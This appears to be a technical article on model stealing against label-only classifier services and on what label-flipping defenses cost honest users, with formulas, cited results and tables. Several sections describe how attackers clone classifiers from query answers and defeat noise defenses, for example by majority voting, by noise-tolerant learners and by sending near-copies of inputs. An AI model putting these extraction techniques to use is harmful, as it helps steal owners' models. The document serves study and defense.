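# What wrong answers cost honest users when a classifier is defended against model stealing

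## What a label-only service reveals, and how the cost of defending it is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph with a dog breed, or a file as "malware" or "harmless". Many owners of good classifiers keep the program on their own servers and sell its answers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) call this machine learning as a service in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*. Customers send inputs over the internet, typically pay by the query, and cannot see the model's parameters or architecture.

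Anyone who can buy a classifier's labels can use them to build a copy of it, which researchers call model stealing or model extraction. Some owners respond by returning wrong labels on purpose. They flip a share of the labels at random, give wrong labels to customers whose queries look suspicious, or plant a few errors that will later identify a stolen copy. Because honest customers use the same interface as copiers, they can receive some of the wrong labels too. Owners have to weigh the accuracy these customers lose against the damage to the copy.

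### Copying a classifier through its answers

To clone a classifier, an attacker collects unlabeled inputs, sends them to the service and trains a model on them, using the service's answers as labels. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers on stealing image classifiers this way. The attacker need not know the target's architecture, and many of the attacks use a different one for the clone. Some attackers repeat the process, using the partly trained clone to choose the next inputs.

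Queries cost money and attract attention, so attackers work within a query budget, which is the maximum number of queries they will send. Oliynyk and colleagues warn that this budget is only an upper bound, because an attack may stop improving long before it has used all its queries.

The copier's choice of inputs also matters. In-distribution inputs resemble the data the owner trained the model for, and out-of-distribution inputs do not. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) gives the example of a copier who has no dog pictures and sends cat pictures to a dog-breed classifier. The classifier must assign every cat a breed, and those answers still carry information about how it distinguishes breeds.

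The attacker wants to copy the classifier's decision boundary. If every possible input is a point in a space, the classifier divides that space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where the predicted class changes. Each answer gives the predicted class at one point, and many well-chosen points show where the regions meet. A label-only service exposes nothing else to copy, because two models that divide the space identically give the same answer to every input.

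### Withholding probabilities does not stop copying

A hard label gives only the predicted class. A soft label gives a probability for every class, such as 70% husky, 28% malamute and small amounts for the rest. These probabilities show which classes the model treats as similar, so one would expect withholding them to make copying much harder. In line with this, *Army of Thieves* reported in 2023 that attacks with the full probabilities performed far better than attacks with labels alone.

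A newer comparison found no such gap. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, a paper about a defense that leaves the label unchanged, also measured copying with no defense in place. Their targets classified two standard collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with ten classes and CIFAR-100 with a hundred. The attacker sent each target its 50,000 training images once, without the true labels, and trained a smaller network on the answers. On CIFAR-100 the clone reached 47.0% accuracy from hard labels and 47.3% from soft labels. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 81.6% and 81.4%. These are averages over three runs, and the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. (The targets themselves scored 71.2% and 92.7%.)

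The tie comes from overconfidence. For the median CIFAR-10 image, the target gave its top class a probability above 0.99999, and the other nine classes shared less than one part in a million. A soft label like that carries almost no more information than a hard one. When Ullah and Khojasteh flattened the probabilities before serving them, the CIFAR-100 clone gained up to 4.7 points, while the CIFAR-10 clone gained nothing. So soft labels can help a copier when they carry information beyond the top class. Well-trained classifiers tend to be confident, and the owner of a confident classifier gains almost nothing by hiding the probabilities. *FlowGuard* (2026) notes that defenses that distort the probabilities need a service that returns soft labels, and that they do not prevent copying from hard ones.

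The attacker in that test had the target's training images, which is a generous assumption. Data-free attacks train the clone without any natural images. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) was an early success with labels alone, and beat the previous best method with 500 times fewer queries. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac, 2025) shows how such attacks work. A generator network turns random noise into images, and the attacker trains it to produce images on which two half-trained clones disagree. When they disagree, at least one of them differs from the target, so the target's label is useful for training. Both clones then learn from the target's labels, and the cycle repeats. With 10 million queries, the clone reached 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against the target's 95.6%, and 56.4% on CIFAR-100 against 77.3%.

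*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (2023) produced a clone that came even closer to its target, a model trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes meant to fool a model). The clone scored 77.9% to the target's 82.6%, but it needed 38.4 million queries. Halving the queries lowered the clone's score by two to four points.

In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) used a small budget of 30,000 queries. They aimed their synthetic images at the clone's own decision boundary and got 43.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That was better than the rival methods they ran with far more queries, but the clone was still a poor classifier.

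In *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a much better result, 81.5% on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 label-only queries, but their clone already scored 80.6% before sending any. Nearly all of its accuracy came from pictures that a commercial-style image generator had drawn from the class names, and no defense at the query interface could have reduced that part. The target's answers mattered more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 45.5% without queries to 60.5% with 150,000.

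| CIFAR-10, hard labels, no defense | Attacker's inputs | Queries | Target accuracy | Clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and Khojasteh | The target's training images | 50,000 | 92.7% | 81.6% |
| Shi and colleagues | Pictures generated from class names | 5,000 | 93.9% | 81.5% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Images synthesized from noise | 10 million | 95.6% | 85.2% |
| *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* | Images synthesized from noise | 38.4 million | 82.6% | 77.9% |

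For very small networks, labels can reveal the parameters themselves. The attack in Ito, Miura and Todo's *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) uses the fact that the decision boundary bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. It locates these bends from labels alone and works back to the weights, layer by layer. It rebuilt trained networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and the copies agreed with the originals on over 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The attacker must know the architecture and be able to send any numbers as input. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a single neuron that almost never switches off can block the attack, and finding an input that switches it off becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. For a classifier of commercial size, the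 trained clone is the more realistic threat.

### Measuring what each side loses

A clone can be scored by clone accuracy, the share of test inputs for which it gives the true label, or by fidelity, the share for which it gives the same label as the original model, right or wrong. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, based their account of model stealing on this distinction. They pointed out that the two goals conflict whenever the original makes mistakes, because a faithful copy has to repeat them. Accuracy matters to a thief who wants to sell a rival service, and fidelity matters to one who wants to rehearse attacks on the original. For a defended service, the clone should be compared with the model's own predictions before the defense alters any of them.

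Benign accuracy loss is how many percentage points of accuracy honest users lose because of the defense. The label-change rate is the share of queries for which the service returns an answer other than the model's own prediction. The label-change rate is usually larger, because changing a prediction that was already wrong does not reduce accuracy.

Kariyappa and Qureshi state the owner's problem as a constrained minimization, in which the owner makes the clone's expected accuracy as low as possible while keeping the accuracy of the served answers at or above a threshold T. Both accuracies are averages over inputs from the owner's problem domain. If the model is 95% accurate and the owner sets T at 90%, the defense can lower the accuracy of the served answers by up to five percentage points.

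The exchange rate is the number of points of clone accuracy removed per point of benign accuracy lost. Ullah and Khojasteh set break-even at 1, reasoning that an owner who loses as much accuracy as the clone does might as well deploy a worse model. An earlier defense, which they adapted from language models, fell below break-even. At one setting it took 12.2 points from the served CIFAR-100 classifier and only 5.9 from a clone trained on its soft labels, an exchange rate of 0.48.

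A defense may also leave the clone's final accuracy unchanged but increase the number of queries needed to reach it. The query multiplier is how many times as many queries the attacker needs, because of the defense, to get an equally good clone. The same defense can look very different under the two measures. The CIFAR-10 clone of Nguyen and colleagues reached about 75% accuracy after 2 million queries and 85% after 10 million. A defense that held it to 75% at 10 million would have lowered its accuracy by ten points and imposed a query multiplier of five. Early in an attack, when the clone is improving fast, the same ten-point loss would correspond to a much smaller multiplier.

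### What random flips cost honest users

The benign cost of the simplest defense follows from arithmetic. Suppose the model is right with probability a, and the owner changes each answer with probability p, paying no attention to whether it was right. With two classes, a changed answer is always the other class. An honest user can then receive the true label in two ways. Either the model was right and the owner left the answer alone, which has probability a(1 − p), or the model was wrong and the flip happened to repair it, which has probability (1 − a)p. The two add up to a − p(2a − 1), so

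benign accuracy loss = p(2a − 1).

At a = 0.95 and p = 0.10, the loss is 0.10 × 0.90, or 9 points. In a thousand queries, the flips make 95 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right. Solving the formula for p gives the highest flip rate an owner can allow, which for the same model is about 5.6% when T is 90%.

With K classes, and the false label drawn evenly from the other K − 1, a flip corrects a wrong answer with probability 1/(K − 1). The loss in accuracy becomes p[a − (1 − a)/(K − 1)]. The second term shrinks quickly as K grows, leaving a loss close to pa. For the CIFAR-100 target above, which is 71.2% accurate, a flip rate of 10% lowers accuracy by 7.1 points. The same flip rate lowers accuracy less on a weaker model only because that model has fewer right answers to change.

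A published noise rate can be higher than the rate at which labels change. A scheme that replaces the label with a random draw from all K classes will sometimes draw the original label again. On a two-class service, "10% noise" of this kind changes 5% of labels and causes half the loss that changing 10% would.

The formula also assumes that the flips are spread evenly. Many defenses concentrate them, and then average accuracy reveals little about which users get the wrong answers. If 2% of honest queries come from clinics with an unusual scanner, and a defense answers all of them wrongly, average accuracy drops by at most two points and may well still meet the threshold T, even though those clinics get only wrong answers. If their scans count as out-of-distribution, the constraint in Kariyappa and Qureshi's formulation does not cover them.

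The same pattern appears in a milder form in the poor tradeoff that Ullah and Khojasteh measured, where the defense changed 26.1% of the CIFAR-100 answers. By the formula, random flips at that rate would have lowered accuracy by about 18.5 points. The actual loss was 12.2 points because the defense first changed answers for inputs whose top two classes were nearly tied, and the model was often already wrong about those. This smaller average loss still fell mostly on users with borderline cases, who may have had the most reason to ask.

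The last distinction is between fresh noise, which is drawn for each query and can give different answers to the same input, and fixed noise, which depends on the input and always gives it the same answer. At a given flip rate, both cause the same expected benign accuracy loss on single queries. Under fresh noise, a user of a two-class service with 10% flips can ask three times and take the majority, which cuts the chance of a flipped answer to 2.8%. This triples the bill, and it works just as well for a copier. Fixed noise prevents this for both of them. An honest user whose input is flipped gets the same wrong answer however often they ask, and the answers give them no reason to doubt it.

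## Flipping labels at random: how much it slows an attacker

The simplest way to spoil the data an attacker collects is to flip a fixed share of all answers at random, regardless of who asks or what the input is. The owner doesn't need a detector, so no honest customer is flagged for sending unusual inputs, and attackers gain nothing by making their queries look ordinary. Every customer faces the same flip rate, which the owner can state in the contract. The defense works with any model and requires no retraining.

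Random flipping also forces the attacker to make more queries, however clever the algorithm. By Claude Shannon's formula for noisy channels, a yes-or-no answer with a 10% chance of being flipped carries at most 0.53 bits of information. An attacker who would otherwise learn a full bit from every answer therefore needs about 1.9 times as many queries. But the number of queries needed rises slowly as more answers are flipped, while honest users get more wrong answers immediately.

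### Asking again and taking the majority

If the noise is redrawn for every query, an attacker can send each input several times and keep the most frequent answer. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) worked out how many queries this takes in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. They observed that model stealing matches a well-studied problem in learning theory, in which a learner makes up inputs and asks an oracle to label them, so any algorithm for that problem is also an attack. Their Proposition 1 shows how to convert an algorithm that works on clean answers into one that works on flipped answers.

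Suppose the algorithm needs q clean answers and fails with probability at most d. If the owner of a two-class service flips each answer with probability p, and p is below 1/2, the attacker can succeed with

8/(1 − 2p)² × q ln(q/d)

queries, and fails with probability at most 2d.

In the proof, the attacker runs the original algorithm but sends each of its q inputs r times and passes on the majority answer. On average, a share 1 − p of the r answers is right, which is more than half, so the majority can be wrong only if the number of right answers falls well below its average. A Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that a sum of independent random variables strays far from its mean, shows that the probability of this is at most exp(−r(1 − 2p)²/8). The chance that at least one of the q votes goes wrong is at most q times as large. Choosing r = 8/(1 − 2p)² × ln(q/d) makes this at most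 d, and the algorithm's own chance of failure adds the other d.

By the formula, an attack that needs 900 clean answers, with p = 0.10 and d = 0.01, must repeat each input 143 times, for a total of about 129,000 queries. An attack that needs ten times as many clean answers would have to repeat each input 172 times, because r grows only with the logarithm of q.

These numbers are far higher than necessary. A tighter bound, with 2 in place of the 8, gives 36 repeats, and an exact calculation of the odds shows that 19 are enough. The attack then takes 17,100 queries, which is still 19 times the clean number. The theoretical minimum is about 1.9 times the clean number, so majority voting wastes most of its queries.

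Proposition 1 also covers flip rates that vary from input to input, provided they all stay below 1/2 by some fixed margin. The owner can avoid this result only by answering some inputs wrongly at least half the time, for example those near the decision boundary. A constant rate of 1/2 or more would also defeat the vote, but it would make a two-class service no more accurate than random guessing.

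### Why an attacker can work with doubtful labels

The logarithm in Proposition 1 comes from requiring all q labels to be right. Each majority vote must then fail with probability below d/q, so longer attacks need more repeats per input. A learner that can tolerate some wrong labels doesn't need these extra repeats.

*Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) presents such a learner for halfspaces, which are two-class models with a flat decision boundary. Its method, dimension coupling, breaks the task into two-dimensional problems, each with a single unknown angle.

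The algorithm starts by treating all angles as equally likely. It then picks a query that splits the total probability evenly between angles that predict "yes" and angles that predict "no". It multiplies the probability of each angle that agrees with the answer by 2(1 − p), and of each angle that disagrees by 2p. If 10% of answers are flipped (p = 0.1), these multipliers are 1.8 and 0.2. A flipped answer lowers the true angle's probability, but correct answers are more common and raise it again. If p is zero, angles that disagree are ruled out and the method becomes an ordinary binary search.

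The attacker doesn't have to be certain of any answer, so the extra logarithm disappears. Chen and colleagues compared this method with majority voting on halfspaces in 1,000 dimensions, giving both the same number of queries. With 1% of the answers flipped, this method's error was about ten times smaller than that of voting. With 20% flipped, it was about a thousand times smaller.

Honest customers can't use this shortcut, because each of them needs one particular label to be right. If the defense flips each answer independently with 10% probability, a customer who sends the same query five times and takes the majority answer has a less than 1% chance of getting a flipped label. A careful customer's bill can therefore rise fivefold, while the attacker's might only double.

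Many attackers do not choose their queries this carefully. They collect labels for a large set of inputs and train a clone on the whole set. For them the relevant theory goes back to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988, and Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a current account of it. Suppose a candidate clone differs from the owner's model on a share e of inputs. It will then disagree with the flipped answers at the rate

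p + (1 − 2p)e.

A perfect clone disagrees with a share p of the answers, and a worse clone always disagrees with more. The flips therefore don't change the ranking of candidate clones, and an attacker with enough labels can pick the one that disagrees least.

With 10% flips, a perfect clone disagrees with 10% of the answers, and a clone that is wrong on 5% of inputs disagrees with 14%. The flips narrow the gap between them from five points to four. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the narrower gap takes (5/4)² = 1.56 times as many labels. For any flip rate p below 1/2, the factor is 1/(1 − 2p)².

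Keeping the flip rate secret does not help much. Diochnos describes a procedure that tries 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on as upper limits for the flip rate, and stops when the best candidate's disagreement rate is safely below the limit. It works when the attacker's candidates include one that matches the model, and the number of queries it needs grows with the same factor, apart from a logarithm. If each query gets fresh noise, the attacker can more simply send one input 1,000 times, which is enough to estimate a 10% flip rate to within about two percentage points.

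These results count labels and ignore computing time, which can help the defender. Finding the candidate with the fewest disagreements can be intractable, and Diochnos proves that it is NP-hard even for rules of the form "answer yes if all of these features are present". An attacker may therefore have enough labels to determine the best clone but be unable to compute it.

The table lists the factor alongside the accuracy honest users lose, p(2a − 1) from the previous section, for a two-class model that is 95% accurate.

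| Answers flipped | Factor 1/(1 − 2p)² | Benign accuracy loss | Accuracy served |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 | 0.9 points | 94.1% |
| 5% | 1.23 | 4.5 points | 90.5% |
| 10% | 1.56 | 9.0 points | 86.0% |
| 25% | 4 | 22.5 points | 72.5% |
| 40% | 25 | 36.0 points | 59.0% |

The factor describes how the number of queries scales with the flip rate, but the exact multiplier depends on the attack. For a perfectly efficient attacker, for example, it is 1.9 when 10% of labels are flipped.

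At low flip rates the factor is roughly 1 + 4p, so the first point of accuracy the owner gives up raises the attacker's requirement by about 4%. Giving up five points lets the owner flip 5.6% of answers, which raises the requirement by 27%. Doubling it takes a flip rate of 14.6% and lowers accuracy for honest users by 13 points. The factor becomes large only as p approaches 1/2, where the answers are nearly useless to everyone. For constant random flips on a two-class service, no setting in this table meets the advice of Zhao and colleagues, which is to calibrate noise so that it disrupts copying without degrading the service too much.

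### The price of a stolen halfspace

Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured how much flipping labels raises the cost of an attack. They attacked a halfspace with 64 input dimensions, trained on a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They priced each query at $0.0001, Amazon's rate at the time, and stopped when the copied boundary's direction was within 10⁻⁴ of the original's. The attack took 900 queries and cost $0.09 without a defense, and took 36,546 queries and cost $3.65 when the service flipped 40% of its answers.

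The defended run took about 40 times as many queries as the undefended run, but the two runs used different algorithms. The undefended run used a method that discards every boundary inconsistent with an answer. A single flipped answer can make this method discard the true boundary, and Chen and colleagues found that it fails under even slight noise. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore switched to dimension coupling for the defended run.

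A fairer baseline would be dimension coupling on clean answers. On the same dataset, an older attack needed 1,879 queries, 2.62 times as many as dimension coupling. That implies about 717 queries for dimension coupling, but at a looser error of 0.01. Without noise, the method runs 63 binary searches, and making each one a hundred times more precise takes between six and seven more queries. This adds about 420 queries, for a clean baseline of about 1,140. By this estimate, the flips multiplied the number of queries by about 32.

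A multiplier of 32 added less than four dollars to the attacker's bill here, but it is a real slowdown and might deter some attackers on a service where copying was already expensive. To slow an attacker that much, the owner of a 95% accurate model would have to serve answers that are right 59% of the time.

### When the same input always gets the same answer

The proof of Proposition 1 fails under fixed noise because it needs the answer to each repeated query to be an independent draw. Learning theorists study fixed noise as a "persistent teacher", the term used in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* (2017).

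Fixed noise stops majority voting, but a competent attacker doesn't need majority voting, and many attacks never repeat an input. A copier who sends 50,000 different photographs once each gets the same kind of data under fixed noise as under fresh noise, because the flips on different photographs are independent in both cases. Fixed noise still preserves the ranking of candidate clones, and the factor is still 1/(1 − 2p)².

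An attacker who wants several answers for an input can send near-copies of it. Chen and colleagues note that the label of a halfspace through the origin depends only on the direction of the input, not on its length. Doubling every number in the input therefore does not change the true label. If the owner's scheme decides each flip from the exact input, it makes an independent decision for the doubled version. With photographs, a barely visible change to a few pixels will usually have the same effect.

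*Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2012) uses this idea in a proof for decision trees under persistent noise. The inputs are strings of n bits. The learner takes a sampled input, selects a few of its bits, and asks for the label under every combination of values for those bits, so three bits require eight labels. It then averages the labels, counting one class as +1 and the other as −1.

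The flips multiply the expected average by 1 − 2p, which leaves its sign unchanged. With 10% flips, an average of 1 becomes 0.8, and the learner can correct for this if it knows p, or search for p if it does not. The queries around each sampled input change only on the order of log n bits. Two inputs sampled from a sufficiently spread-out distribution differ in far more bits than that, so the learner almost never queries the same input twice. We can therefore analyze noise that is fixed for each input as if it were drawn fresh for each query.

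Averaging the labels of neighboring inputs helps an attacker only where those inputs share a true label, so it is less accurate close to the decision boundary. The owner can also counter averaging by rounding inputs before deciding whether to flip, so that near-copies share one decision. Each flip then covers a small region of inputs, and neither the attacker nor an honest user can average it away within that region. A user who takes a second photograph of the same dog may get the same wrong breed again.

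### Services with more than two classes

Chandrasekaran and colleagues note in a footnote that with more classes, the vote can succeed even when most answers are wrong. Suppose a service with ten classes flips 60% of its answers and draws each false label evenly from the other nine. A customer who asks once then gets the model's own label 40% of the time and each false label only 6.7% of the time. An attacker who repeats the input 50 times can identify the model's label with over 99% confidence.

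If an attacker repeats a query enough times, the most frequent answer will be the model's own as long as the flip probability p is below 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 90% for ten classes and 99% for a hundred. An owner could lower it by always substituting the same false label for a given input, such as the model's second choice. The vote would then fail once p passed 1/2, as it does with two classes, but most customers would get the second choice.

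More classes also weaken the defense at ordinary flip rates. When the false labels are spread evenly, a candidate clone that is wrong about an input seldom matches the flipped label by luck. With K classes and a flip rate of p, the gap between good and bad clones is multiplied by 1 − pK/(K − 1), compared with 1 − 2p for two classes. At 10% flips, the attacker needs 1.24 times as many labels as without flipping if there are a hundred classes, and 1.56 times as many if there are two. Honest users of a 95% accurate model lose slightly more accuracy with a hundred classes, 9.5 points instead of 9.0.

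Even a small factor can add hundreds of dollars to the cost of an expensive attack. The ten-million-query attack on CIFAR-10 described in the previous section would cost $1,000 at $0.0001 per query. If the theory applied to it, flipping 10% of labels would add about $270, and honest users would lose about 9.5 points of accuracy.

### A test on graph neural networks

The theory may not carry over, because it describes a learner that picks the best candidate from a limited set. A large neural network can fit the flipped labels along with the correct ones, and then it reproduces some of the errors. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) tested the defense on graph neural networks, which classify items using both their features and their links to other items. For example, such a network might assign a product to a category partly based on what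 people buy with it.

The attack in this study is designed to use very few queries. The first part of the clone is an untrained network with random weights, which turns each item and its links into a list of numbers. The attacker sorts these lists into 100 clusters, asks the target to label the item closest to the center of each cluster, and trains a small classifier on the 100 answers. This classifier is the only part of the clone that learns from the target, so the clone has less room to memorize flipped labels.

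Podhajski and colleagues ran the attack on five datasets, against both an undefended target and one that flipped 10% of its predictions. The accuracies are averages over three runs. The exchange rates in the last column assume that honest users lose about a tenth of the target's accuracy, based on the formula for many classes.

| Dataset | Target accuracy | Clone, no defense | Clone, 10% flips | Clone's loss | Approximate exchange rate |
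|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 94.8% | 82.5% | 79.1% | 3.4 points | 0.4 |
| CS | 93.9% | 78.4% | 77.9% | 0.5 points | 0.1 |
| Physics | 96.0% | 91.2% | 90.0% | 1.2 points | 0.1 |
| Photo | 93.0% | 86.8% | 82.5% | 4.3 points | 0.5 |
| WikiCS | 72.5% | 65.5% | 62.7% | 2.8 points | 0.4 |

The clone lost 2.4 points on average. Honest users would have lost about nine points on the first four datasets and seven on WikiCS, much more than the clone lost on any of the five. On CS, the clone's loss was smaller than the variation between runs.

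Flipping did much better against a cruder attack, in which the attacker chose the 100 queries at random and trained the whole clone on the answers. The clone's accuracy fell from 47.0% to 28.6% on Reddit and from 81.2% to 68.1% on Photo. Those losses are about 1.9 and 1.4 times what honest users would have lost. But on CS the same attack did slightly better with the flips, and on Physics and WikiCS it lost less than a point. An owner who relies on the Reddit result is assuming that the attacker will not use the better method.

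Very small query budgets may also favor the defender. In a separate test on Pubmed, a network of medical papers, the attacker had ten queries, so on average one label was wrong. The clone's accuracy fell from 67.0% to 57.2%, while honest users of the 80.0% accurate target would have lost seven or eight points. But the results varied by six or seven points between runs, so three runs are too few to establish that the clone lost more accuracy than honest users would have.

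The fidelity figures from the five-dataset test make the defense look stronger than it was. On Reddit, the better attack's fidelity dropped from 82.7% to 71.2%, over three times the drop in accuracy. This is probably because fidelity under the defense was measured against the answers after flipping. If the owner flips a tenth of the answers, a clone that matches 79% of the model's own predictions will match only about 71% of the altered set of answers. CS, Physics and Photo follow the same pattern, but on WikiCS fidelity hardly changed.

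Podhajski and colleagues used the same number of queries with and without the defense, so their results give an exchange rate but don't show how many more labels the attacker would have needed to regain the lost 2.4 points.

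## Giving wrong answers only to suspicious queries

Random flips harm honest users so much because every customer gets them at the same rate. An owner who could recognize an attacker's queries could give wrong answers only to those. This may be possible because customers mostly send the kind of input the service was built for, while attackers rarely have many realistic inputs and send substitutes, such as pictures of other subjects, altered copies of a few genuine examples, or synthetic images.

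Giving wrong answers only to suspicious queries could hinder attackers much more than random errors do, for the same loss of accuracy. In *Defense Against Model Stealing Based on Account-Aware Distribution Discrepancy*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest kind of detector, which flags an input when the model's highest class probability is low. Their target model classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and the attacker sent it pictures of clothing. A threshold that flagged 5% of the genuine digits flagged 95% of the clothing. If every flagged query got a wrong answer, honest users would lose at most five percentage points of accuracy, and the attacker would see the model's real prediction for only 5% of its queries. By comparison, randomly flipping answers on a two-class service, with the same five-point loss, makes an attacker send only 27% more queries.

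Wrong answers on this scale also defeat the methods that overcome random flips, because those methods need the model's own label to be the most common answer. An attacker could still try to keep only the genuine answers, but Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that this takes many more queries. If 5% of queries get a genuine answer, the attacker needs 20 times as many queries to collect the usual number of good labels. The attacker also has to recognize the genuine answers. High confidence can identify them, but only if the service returns probabilities.

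This approach assumes that attackers send unusual inputs and that honest customers do not. *MISLEADER* (2025), a paper on a rival defense, criticizes the first assumption.

### How Adaptive Misinformation works

Later papers on targeted defenses often use Kariyappa and Qureshi's Adaptive Misinformation as a baseline. It combines a detector, a second model that gives wrong answers, and a switch between that model and the defended classifier.

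The detector counts a query as in-distribution if the model's highest class probability, y, is above a threshold τ. Neural networks can be confident even about inputs unlike anything they have seen, so the owner first trains the model on outliers as well, a technique called outlier exposure. The model learns the correct class for ordinary training images, but learns to give every class the same probability for images from an unrelated collection. This makes it less confident about unfamiliar inputs in general.

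The owner trains the second model, the misinforming model, on the ordinary training images but with a reversed penalty:

penalty = −log(1 − probability given to the correct class).

The penalty is close to zero when the model gives the correct class almost no probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 1, so the model learns to avoid the correct class.

The service then blends the two models' outputs. The misinforming model gets weight α and the true model gets weight 1 − α, where

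α = 1/(1 + e^(1000(y − τ))).

The factor of 1,000 makes the change very abrupt. With τ at 0.900, the misinforming model contributes less than 1% of the answer for an input with y = 0.905 and more than 99% for one with y = 0.895. A label-only service would in effect return the true model's label above the threshold and the misinforming model's label below it. The noise is fixed, so an honest user whose query falls below the threshold can't discover the error by asking again.

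Raising τ catches more attack queries and also more honest ones. (Kariyappa and Qureshi's text describes lowering τ as the stricter setting, but their formula implies the opposite.)

The design needs more than two classes. With only two, a wrong answer reveals the right one, so an attacker whose queries were all flagged could reverse every label.

### Results when the attacker sees probabilities

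Kariyappa and Qureshi tested the defense on four image tasks: handwritten digits, clothing, the ten everyday categories of CIFAR-10, and 17 species of flower. In the main attack, called KnockoffNets, the attacker sent each classifier 50,000 images from a different collection, such as handwritten letters for the digit classifier and general photographs for the flower classifier. The attacker used the same architecture as the target, which makes copying easier.

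The defense lowered clone accuracy by up to 40 points while honest users lost less than 0.5 points. In the best-known comparison, on the flower task, the clone reached only 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning, an earlier defense. The service was 91.1% accurate with either defense and 98.2% accurate with none. Honest users therefore lost about seven points in this comparison, far more than the headline figure of 0.5.

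Prediction poisoning has no detector and mixes every answer with a distribution chosen to push the clone's training in the wrong direction, so strengthening it hurts customers as well as attackers. On the digit and flower tasks, the clone was still close to 50% accurate when the poisoning had reduced the service's own accuracy to zero. Kariyappa and Qureshi explain that a poisoned answer is still correlated with the true one, so the clone can learn from it. The misinforming model's answers are much less correlated with the true ones.

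In an ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, replacing the misinforming model with an untrained random network weakened the defense on the digit task. Training a model to be wrong therefore helps, but much of the protection came from outlier exposure. On the clothing task, a clone of an ordinary model reached 65.9%, while a clone of an outlier-trained model reached 39.5% even when the service gave no deliberately wrong answers. The outlier-trained model spreads its probabilities almost evenly over unfamiliar images, so the attacker learns little from them. A label-only service still has to name one class, which may give the attacker more information than a nearly flat set of probabilities.

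The figure of 0.5 points probably leaves out part of the loss in accuracy. Kariyappa and Qureshi's listed accuracies for their undefended models were measured after outlier training, so a comparison with them would not show any accuracy lost in that training.

### Results when the attacker sees only labels

When Kariyappa and Qureshi had the KnockoffNets attacker train on labels alone, the clones were less accurate than those trained on probabilities. In their tests of Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, an attack that starts from 150 genuine examples and repeatedly alters them to produce new queries, labels sometimes gave the better clone. Against that attack, Adaptive Misinformation did about as well as prediction poisoning or slightly better.

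Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023) retested both defenses in *Isolation and Induction* and reported results for label-only clones separately. They adjusted the defenses to have similar accuracy on benign queries. They compared them with an ordinary model, so the losses below include any accuracy lost through outlier training. The attacker sent 50,000 images from another collection.

| Task | Benign loss, Adaptive Misinformation | Benign loss, prediction poisoning | Clone, no defense | Clone, Adaptive Misinformation | Clone, prediction poisoning |
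|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 0.05 points | 0.00 points | 98.8% | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 0.22 points | 0.02 points | 58.0% | 14.2% | 44.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.41 points | 0.40 points | 69.6% | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.63 points | 1.19 points | 27.4% | 16.0% | 18.6% |

On clothing, Adaptive Misinformation came close to the ideal of ruining the clone without reducing accuracy for customers. On digits it had almost no effect, perhaps because the task is easy enough to learn from a few genuine answers. The two CIFAR tasks fell in between. For each point of benign accuracy lost, the clone lost about 16 points on CIFAR-10 and about seven on CIFAR-100, well above break-even. But prediction poisoning, which doesn't try to identify attackers, brought the clone's accuracy to within three points of the same level on both tasks.

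The defense had little effect against the attack that alters genuine examples. The label-only clone lost at most 1.5 points on any task and gained 0.4 on digits. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the altered images staying close to the training data. The attack produced poor clones on the CIFAR tasks even without a defense, so it mainly threatens the simpler classifiers.

### Why a test set understates the honest cost

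The benign cost of a targeted defense depends only on the honest queries it flags, since all the others get the same answers as before. If F is the share of honest queries flagged, A is the true model's accuracy on them, and B is the misinforming model's accuracy on them, then

benign accuracy loss = F × (A − B).

Suppose the detector flags 2% of honest queries, and the true model is right on 60% of those while the misinforming model is right on 5%. Accuracy on honest queries then falls by 1.1 percentage points. The drop is smaller than the 2% flagged mainly because the true model was already wrong on 40% of the flagged queries.

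The formula also gives a lower limit on the share of honest queries a defense flags. A − B can't be more than 1, so the seven-point loss on the flower task means the detector flagged at least 7% of honest queries.

Researchers usually estimate F from a held-out test set, which comes from the same collection as the training images. Real customers have other cameras, other lighting and other habits. If a share u of honest traffic is unusual, the overall loss is

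(1 − u) × loss on typical queries + u × loss on unusual queries,

and a standard test set measures only the loss on typical queries. Imagine a service that loses 0.5 points on its test set but gets 10% of its traffic from unfamiliar cameras. If the detector flags 40% of those images, with A at 75% and B at 5%, customers with such cameras lose 28 points. The average loss is then about 3.3 points, more than six times the test-set figure.

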